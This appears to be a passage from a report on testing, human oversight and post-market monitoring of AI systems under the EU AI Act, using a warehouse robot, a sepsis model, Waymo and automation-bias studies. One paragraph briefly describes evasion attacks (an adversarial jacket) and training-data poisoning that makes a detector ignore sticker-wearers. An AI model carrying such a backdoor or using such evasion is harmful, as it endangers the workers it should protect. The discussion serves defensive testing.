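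A random fault is a breakdown in the equipment or its signals, such as a loose cable, a corrupted memory cell or a camera that freezes. Engineers test for these faults by deliberately causing them. They can unplug the camera, delay its pictures, or keep feeding the detector the same picture of an empty aisle, and check each time that the robot stops. The frozen picture is the worst of these faults because the detector will correctly report that the picture contains nobody. A simple program that checks whether new pictures are arriving can catch it.

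Passing the test shows that a robot copes with the faults the engineers thought of, usually one at a time. The test does not cover misses that occur when every part is working. Stopping is safe for a pallet robot, but not for every product. A ventilator that switched itself off at the first sign of trouble could kill the patient.

Distribution shift, such as a move to a warehouse with different lamps, needs another kind of test. The maker's training pictures come from six warehouses. If the maker mixes them and sets aside a tenth for testing, the test pictures will show the same floors, lamps and uniforms as the training pictures, and the result will probably overstate how well the system will work in a new warehouse. A better test is to train on five warehouses and test on the sixth, repeating this until each warehouse has been used once for testing. The worst of the six results is more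 useful to a cautious buyer than the average.

Good results in all six warehouses do not guarantee good results in a seventh, particularly if the six belong to one company or are in one country. The maker can widen the test by darkening pictures, blurring them or changing the colour of clothes, but it will think of only some of the changes that customers will meet.

Someone may also manipulate the input, for instance by wearing a jacket designed to fool the detector. To test for this, the maker can hire specialists, give them the detector's weights and a fixed amount of time, and drive the robot towards a mannequin in whatever jacket they produce. If the specialists fail, the maker has learned that these people could not fool the detector with these methods in this time, but a later attacker may know a better method.

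Average detection rates mean little when someone is trying to evade the detector. If it recognises the mannequin in 999 jackets out of 1,000, an attacker will wear the one that makes it fail. Mathematical proofs can sometimes rule out a class of attacks, for instance by showing that no change of up to two shades per pixel would make the detector miss the person in a given picture. As Tamponi and colleagues note, such proofs depend on restrictive assumptions. The proof in this example would cover only the pictures that the engineers had checked, and it would not rule out an attack that uses a jacket.

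Article 15 also covers attackers who tamper with the training data. They could add pictures that train the detector to ignore anyone wearing a certain sticker. An ordinary test would not reveal this unless someone in it wore the sticker, so the maker has to control who can change the training data.

How much to spend on protecting against attacks depends on who would want to carry one out. Few people have a reason to make themselves invisible to a heavy robot, but a blackmailer or a disgruntled contractor might want to make others invisible. The AI Act allows for this by requiring security measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For most warehouses, unfamiliar scenes are probably the more urgent problem, since they can occur without an attacker.

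### What an average can hide

Rare situations can cause most of the danger while barely affecting the average. The table applies the miss rates from the technical file to a warehouse with 5,000 encounters a day, using the camera detector alone.

| Person in the robot's path | Encounters per day | Misses in the maker's tests | Expected misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in full view | 4,900 | 9 in 9,400 | 4.7 |
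| Kneeling | 50 | 24 in 400 | 3.0 |
| Half hidden by boxes | 50 | 17 in 200 | 4.3 |

The detector works in 99.76% of encounters. Kneeling and half-hidden people account for 2% of encounters but about 60% of the misses. Improving detection of standing people would raise the average detection rate but leave most of the danger.

The average can be even less informative about a small group of people. Suppose one worker uses a wheelchair, meets a robot once a day, and the detector misses her 30% of the time. A robot would fail to detect her about twice a week, but the overall miss rate would rise only from 0.239% to 0.245%, too little for anyone to notice. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it does not expressly require separate error rates for them. The maker should publish those rates anyway, along with the number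 of tests behind each one, because a perfect score from four runs with a wheelchair is almost no evidence that the detector is reliable.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

An AI system can appear to perform much worse when outsiders test it in a different place. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

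Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays there in 2018 and 2019. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an area under the curve of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. Given one random patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients but identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed.

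Distribution shift is a plausible cause of the gap, since the hospital was new and the data came from later years, but it may not explain all of it. The two sides were also partly measuring different things, because Epic had defined sepsis by the codes hospitals use for billing. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the team who considered that definition imprecise but said Epic's analysis was not wrong.

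Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would also miss more patients with sepsis. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other and does not make the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

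In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training reduces the mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients, but it also gives each hospital a different model that needs its own test.

The model was a form of logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that experts can usually read, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept the details secret. The Michigan team found the problem without seeing the formula, by comparing the model's scores with what happened to patients. Any large hospital could have done the same before switching on the alerts.

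### How many clean encounters are enough

The Michigan team could compare the model's scores with thousands of sepsis cases. A good robot, however, makes dangerous misses so rarely that its maker may see none during testing. The maker then has to work out how strongly that result supports the robot's safety.

Let p be the chance of a dangerous miss in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

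(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of at most one dangerous miss in 10 million encounters, a robot needs to complete 30 million encounters without a dangerous miss.

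Five test robots with 1,000 encounters a day each would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to record 30 million encounters. A thousand robots would take 30 days. But a maker usually has a thousand robots in working warehouses only after it has sold them. It therefore gathers much of the evidence that the robot is safe enough to sell after the sale, by testing it around the first customers' workers, whether or not they have been told.

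The requirement is also stricter than it looks. A robot that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of passing. A robot with a true miss rate ten times lower, at one in 100 million encounters, would still fail about a quarter of the time. If one miss occurs during testing, the maker needs about 47 million encounters in total, instead of 30 million, to support the same claim.

Under the rule, a short test proves little about small groups. After 300 runs with wheelchair users without a miss, the maker can say only that the miss rate for them is probably below 1%.

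The biggest difficulty is making sure the encounters are independent. If the same worker walks past the same robot 100 times in the same vest and under the same lamps, the maker learns much less than it would from 100 different workers. Thirty million encounters in June are weak evidence of how the robot will perform on dark December afternoons. It may be better to count warehouses than encounters. If the maker picks six warehouses at random and the robot does well in all of them, it could still do badly in up to 39% of all warehouses, by the same 95% standard. More encounters in those six would not change that figure.

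Someone also has to check that the robot handled each encounter safely. If the robot fails to detect a worker and she jumps aside, its log may show an empty aisle. The maker therefore needs a second source, such as ceiling cameras, and people or software to compare it with the log.

The maker can collect some of the evidence earlier. It can install the detector in robots that still work behind a light curtain and record when it would have stopped the robot. Nobody depends on the detector during this period, but people seldom step in front of a fenced robot, so encounters will accumulate slowly. Simulation can supply millions of encounters overnight, though a simulated worker may be easier or harder to detect than a real one. The maker can also sell the robot at half speed for the first months and raise the speed limit as the record grows. Article 9 requires some learning of this kind, because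 providers must keep revising their risk assessment with data from after the sale.

### What an update does to the count

Strictly speaking, the count restarts every three months, when the maker retrains the detector. The five test robots would complete about 455,000 encounters between updates, enough to support a claim of one miss in roughly 150,000. The fleet of 1,000 would reach its 30 million encounters after a month, but the result would apply for only two more months before the next update.

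If the new version behaves almost identically to the old one, the maker need not discard all the old evidence. It can run both versions on stored recordings and examine every scene in which they disagree. If the new version detects everybody the old one did in 30 million recorded encounters, most of the old record should carry over to similar conditions. However, the recordings cannot show how people would react to a robot that brakes earlier or later than before, and keeping millions of pictures of workers raises data protection problems. A maker might reasonably update less often, but this would leave known weaknesses in place for longer. The best interval depends on whether those weaknesses are worse than the uncertainty an update introduces.

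### Driverless cars, before and after release

Driverless cars are the best-documented example of safety evidence arriving after release. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that they used a target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for American drivers. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it was at least as safe. The most any developer had then driven was about 1.3 million miles, according to Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*.

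Answering some questions required far more driving, up to hundreds of billions of miles, because a small improvement on human drivers is harder to distinguish from luck than a large one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles, and that test drives alone could not establish safety before release.

By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It accumulated those miles while carrying passengers, so the 2016 warning about testing before release was sound. Waymo's analysis found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its cars were in roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from its human benchmark, a difference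 too large to be explained by chance.

Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275-million-mile threshold for deaths, but that threshold assumes that none occur. The company says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. Even after ten years and with a very successful business, Waymo has therefore answered the question about injuries but not the one about deaths.

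The result depends heavily on which human crash rate is used for comparison. Waymo takes crashes involving human drivers from police records in the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly one third of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles counts vehicles in crashes on city streets, while the national figure behind the 2016 debate, 0.77 injuries per million miles, counts injured people on all roads. Comparing the two directly could mislead readers into thinking that Waymo was barely better than a human driver.

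In *Rise of the machines*, an independent check using a different method, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage, but they chose the crashes themselves and counted doubtful cases against the company.

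The two analyses differ most in their estimates of how dangerous human drivers are. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues arrive at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo focuses on the busy streets its taxis use, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo does much better than human drivers on either benchmark, but if its true advantage had been only 20%, the conclusion might have depended on which benchmark was used.

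The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars seldom hit the vehicle in front, so in many of the remaining crashes somebody else drove into the Waymo car. They also found a slightly higher crash rate with cyclists than for human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's later analysis, which covers more than five times the mileage, shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

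The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers has other limits. Waymo's five cities get little snow, and the company could not adjust for the time of day. About half of its cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people who could be injured. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than this average and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver. Cars with a low crash rate can still have specific faults, for which Waymo has had to issue safety recalls.

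Waymo also combines the results of many software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The statistics therefore describe its record over several years and cannot establish that last week's update is safe. Waymo says it tests each version against acceptance criteria before release, then uses the crash record to check whether this process works. The robot's maker could sensibly do the same.

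Waymo's record is useful because American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the government, and police records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets. No comparable register exists for near misses between workers and forklifts. Even for cars, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and it does so voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require these figures from every company, because a crash count means little without the distance driven.

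## Designing human oversight and testing whether it works

However many encounters a maker counts, some risk remains, and the AI Act relies on people to deal with part of it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to do five things:

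1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of the danger of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 does not set how many errors an overseer must catch for any system.

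The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the relevant authority. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before starting to use a high-risk system.

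These deployer duties do not cover machinery, so the maker may have to build a robot that someone can oversee even though the AI Act does not require the warehouse owner to appoint anyone to oversee it.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, so having a person present is not enough. The Commission took a similar position in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification. A company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who cannot actually overturn its output.

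### Approving, supervising and stopping

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual terms for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Reviewing overall results takes little effort, but the reviewer learns of individual harm late. Any of these arrangements can include a stop function.

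| Form of oversight | Time needed | Information needed | Authority needed | Suitable products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Enough to reach an independent judgement before anything happens | The evidence in the case as well as the system's output | To refuse without a penalty for the delay | Diagnostic software, screening of job applicants |
| Supervising and intervening | Enough to notice a problem, decide and act before harm occurs | A signal that distinguishes dangerous behaviour from merely unusual behaviour | To take control or change the output immediately | Slow industrial processes, fleets of robots that can wait for help |
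| Stopping | Very little, but the control must be within reach | Only that something is wrong | For anyone nearby, without asking permission | Machines that are safe when they stand still |

Suppose the warehouse with 5,000 encounters a day operates for 16 hours a day. If a person had to approve a robot's response to each one, a request would arrive every 11 or 12 seconds, and each robot would stand still until the person answered.

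Supervision is no better against a sudden miss. If a worker steps out two metres ahead of a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second, a supervisor watching on a screen has about a second to notice, decide and press a button. She would also have to be alert at that moment, which gets harder as the robot improves and misses become rarer. If the robot met its target of one dangerous miss in 10 million encounters, a supervisor who watched all 5,000 daily encounters would see a miss about every five and a half years. She can still be useful with slower problems, such as a leaning load or a robot that keeps hesitating at the same corner.

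A stop button on the robot is in the wrong place for a worker in its path. Buttons on the shelves, or a remote control on her belt, would serve her better. After a first incident, a manager can also halt the whole fleet before the same fault hurts someone else. But if the owner reprimands workers for lost time, they will soon learn not to press the button.

Approval becomes practical once the robot has stopped. The maker could have the software judge when the aisle is clear and propose a restart. A remote operator would then check the camera picture and approve or refuse. Nobody is in danger while she decides, and if she is distracted, the robot waits. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, consider it more informative to say whether a machine acts unless someone halts it or acts only when instructed than to say whether a human is "in the loop".

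### When an overseer makes things worse

Suppose the software proposes 10,000 restarts, and in 10 of them somebody is still in the way. The operator catches 6 of these errors, but she also wrongly refuses 1% of the 9,990 correct proposals, which is about 100. Her review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to about 104, counting the 4 errors she missed and the 100 restarts she should have allowed.

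Whether she is worth having depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Her work pays if

6 × (cost of a missed error) > 100 × (cost of a wrong override),

so a missed error has to cost about 17 times as much as a wrong override. For the robot, it certainly does. A wrong refusal delays a pallet by a few minutes, while a missed error could crush somebody's leg. But if the software sorted parcels, and either kind of mistake sent one parcel to the wrong depot, the overseer would have increased the number of lost parcels tenfold.

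More generally, let e be the system's error rate, h the share of errors that the overseer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. The break-even ratio of the two costs is

(1 − e) × f ÷ (e × h).

If an update reduces the errors from 10 to 1 in 10,000 and the operator works as before, the ratio rises from 17 to about 167. With the original 10 errors, the ratio rises to 50 if she catches only 2 of them instead of 6, and falls to 1.7 if her wrong refusals are reduced to 0.1%. A maker can therefore make oversight worthwhile by helping the operator recognise correct proposals, for example with a second camera angle, as well as by helping her catch errors.

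The calculation leaves out her time. At ten seconds per decision, 10,000 decisions take almost 28 hours. The maker should ask whether spending the same money on a heat sensor would prevent more than six errors.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever of the two was better alone. These results conflict with what legislators seem to assume, that a person and a machine make fewer mistakes together than either would alone.

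The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. For example, Cabrera and colleagues gave similar people the same kind of help on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This is a problem for laws that require human oversight, because companies have most reason to buy AI for the tasks it does better than their staff.

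Two years later, the same researchers found the same pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the exact figures may contain errors. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those studies may have differed in other ways too.

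These analyses mostly concern average performance, whereas an overseer is supposed to prevent the rare errors that hurt people. The restart operator would count as a failure in a study of average accuracy, because she raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 104, even though she makes the warehouse safer. The evidence is a good reason not to assume that adding a person helps, but it does not show that people are useless as a safeguard.

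A well-designed combination of AI and human judgment can also improve outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups, and the AI group had no more cancers appear between screenings than the standard group. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

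### Following the machine into error

Human oversight matters most when the system is wrong, which is also when automation bias causes harm. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped them. The 30% error rate was also higher than most hospitals would accept.

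*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include unaided reading. Ten readers from the British screening programme examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The AI had only left a suspicious area unmarked, and the readers seem to have taken this as reassurance. The operator who restarts the robot faces the same risk, because her screen shows no mark when a person goes undetected. On cases where the AI raised false alarms, however, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. Since everybody read without AI first, practice may explain some of this improvement.

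The fall from 71% to 39% shows why it is a mistake for a maker to treat the person as an independent check. If an AI missed 100 of every 1,000 cancers, readers working unaided would miss 29 of those 100, while readers using the AI would miss 61. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, so the real effect may be smaller, but a maker who multiplies the AI's miss rate by the unaided readers' miss rate will probably underestimate how many cancers are missed.

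Experience seems to help people resist AI errors, though not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%, unlike those in the mammography experiment.

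These problems don't justify removing the AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found that people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. At these rates, an AI that was right three times out of four would raise accuracy by about nine points overall. Students lost 9.6 points after incorrect feedback, twice the average, so a deployer should think carefully before assigning oversight to its most junior staff.

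Article 14 relies on awareness of automation bias, which a deployer can most easily provide through training. One randomised trial suggests that training may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial did not test whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

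Changing what the overseer sees may work better. The same team tested this with 72 trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors. Language models may be good at spotting planted errors and worse at spotting mistakes that they would all make. A green light on such a mistake would add to the doctor's false confidence.

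### Losing the skill to take over

An overseer who has to take over also needs to be able to do the job herself. The main evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, doctors in a randomised trial of 685 patients found such a growth in 54.8% of examinations with AI and 40.4% without it.

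Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers did not assign patients at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or doctors may have chosen to use the AI on those who seemed more likely to have growths. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured loss of skill. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but nobody knows how large it is or how long any loss lasts.

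Sánchez suggests regular audits of how well staff perform without AI, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how often to hold them. A hospital could start by scheduling some examinations without AI every month, though it would have to justify giving those patients a lower chance of detection. Similarly, if the robots in the warehouse stop reliably for years, workers may lose the habit of looking before they step into an aisle. Training the operators cannot solve this problem.

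### A licence for bad systems and a person to blame

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. The rules assume that people can effectively oversee algorithms, and as Wilson and colleagues recount, he sees no evidence for this. Such rules let public agencies adopt a flawed system and escape responsibility for the results by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions. On this view, a weak safeguard is worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the system itself.

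Adding a nominal reviewer can sometimes give a company a legal advantage. European data protection law gives people certain rights only against decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may be able to avoid those rights by adding a human signature. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for advertising a human in the loop without evidence that the human has any effect. The Commission's draft guidelines would block one such tactic under the AI Act, but an official with the power to overturn a decision and only 15 seconds to do so might still satisfy them.

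The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A well-known example is the safety driver who was prosecuted after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

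Both arguments are convincing about untested oversight, but neither shows that oversight must fail, as the Swedish screening trial illustrates. Green himself wants agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. Gaube and colleagues propose treating it as one layer of a safety system and judging it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A light curtain has to meet the same standard, and a statement in the technical file that the beam is present would not be enough.

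### How to test an overseer

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An assessor can use a checklist to check whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This takes little effort, but the doctors in Pakistan would have passed the training item. The assessor can instead have overseers work with the system and measure how many errors they catch.

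Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis and chose drug doses before and after seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those for which they asked for a senior opinion.

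The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 1% of an AI's recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. That may be acceptable, since the doctor's own dose is often just as good, but a hospital would want to know the rate before buying the system. The doctors in the study had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors would probably catch fewer errors on a busy ward.

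The robot's maker could test its restart operators along the same lines.

1. It sets the pass mark beforehand. If its risk assessment assumes that operators catch 60% of wrong proposals and refuse no more than 1% of correct ones, those are the figures they have to achieve.
2. It tests the people who will do the job, on ordinary shifts with the ordinary workload, including the last hour of the night.
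3. It inserts recorded scenes in which somebody is still in the aisle and the software proposes a restart. No robot moves if the operator approves one of these, and she learns of her mistake soon afterwards.
4. It shows the same scenes to other operators without the software's proposal. If they catch many more of the people, the proposal is causing automation bias and the maker should redesign the screen.
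5. It repeats the test after updates that change the kind of errors the software makes, and when the staff or their workload changes.

If the operators catch the errors in 6 out of 10 planted scenes, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, whereas if they catch 60 out of 100, it is probably between 50% and 70%. At the natural rate of 10 errors in 10,000 proposals, 100 errors would take 100,000 proposals. It is better to spread the planted errors over several months than to plant many in a single afternoon, because operators who meet one every few minutes will be far more alert than usual. Airports also spread out the images of weapons they insert into the X-rays of real luggage.

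Telling operators about their mistakes may also improve their work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that people and AI tended to do better together in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. This finding is tentative because the studies also differed in other ways. If feedback does help, the maker should keep planting scenes after the test, since operators who stop receiving feedback may get worse.

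Testing of this kind is expensive and requires people who know how to run experiments. Langer and colleagues point out that small companies may struggle to afford the tests, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. They suggest combining the two approaches by running experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. The robot's maker could run the full test once for each new design and give warehouse owners a smaller set of planted scenes to use with their own staff.

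The records would also protect the operators. If operators catch only 60% of planted errors under good conditions, an employer cannot reasonably blame one of them for missing a real person at four in the morning. If they fall short of the pass mark, the maker can no longer count them as a safeguard in its risk assessment and would have to reduce the danger another way, for instance with a laser scanner that blocks the restart while anything is within two metres of the robot.

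## Monitoring products in use and ordering corrections

Planted scenes can show a maker how alert its restart operators are, but the maker also has to find out how the robots behave in warehouses it has never visited. The AI Act makes this a duty for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, a provider must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that the system still meets the requirements. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance, with a template, on the monitoring plan that forms part of the technical file. Makers of Section A products such as the doll may build the plan into monitoring they already do under product law, if this protects people equally well.

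### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

A useful plan specifies which signals trigger a review, and at what levels, before any data arrive. Injuries and complaints are obvious signals, but they come late. Suppose the robot also has a heat sensor that detects everyone the camera misses. In the warehouse with 5,000 encounters a day, the camera misses about 12 people a day, and the heat sensor stops the robot instead. Even if nothing changes, the daily number of misses will vary by chance, reaching 23 or more on about one day in 330.

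If the maker has 200 such customers and starts a review whenever the count reaches 23, it will investigate about four false alarms a week. But it will notice real changes quickly. If new lamps doubled the misses to 24 a day, the count would reach 23 on about six days in ten. Raising the trigger to 30 would end nearly all the false alarms, but the maker would then take about a week on average to notice the doubling.

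The maker can only count events recorded in the data it receives. Under Article 72, some of that data is expected to come from deployers, but the AI Act's deployer duties don't cover machinery, so the maker would need a contract with the warehouse owner to get the robots' records. The owner may hesitate to share them because they also show how closely its staff follow the safety rules.

### Reporting an accident

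A serious incident, under the AI Act, is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report it to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The deadlines are:

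- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if somebody has died;
- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several countries.

These are maximum periods, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects the system was the cause. It may send an incomplete report and finish it later. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a warehouse owner who waits 12 days before telling the provider may leave the provider only three days to report.

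Opacity makes it hard to judge whether an AI system probably caused an incident. A provider that cannot explain why the robot kept moving might argue that it doesn't yet know whether the detector was to blame. The outer time limits weaken this argument because they run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, not from when it can explain it. But an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a reluctant provider can still dispute that link. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious enough to report.

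Near misses are a bigger gap in incident reporting. No report is due if a worker gets out of the robot's way in time, even if this happens every day. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for authorities. But for a robot that seldom hits anyone, the early warnings are in the maker's monitoring data, which an authority sees only if it asks.

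Makers of medical devices already report injuries under medical device law, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

### What an authority can order

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. In that time, it can order the maker to slow the robots down, though it can rarely find out why a learned detector failed.

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the fuller procedure. An authority with good reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether it complies with the AI Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. The company must make the correction throughout the EU. If it fails to, the authority can ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. The authority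 then notifies the other member states and the Commission, and the measure counts as justified if nobody objects within three months. A separate article covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

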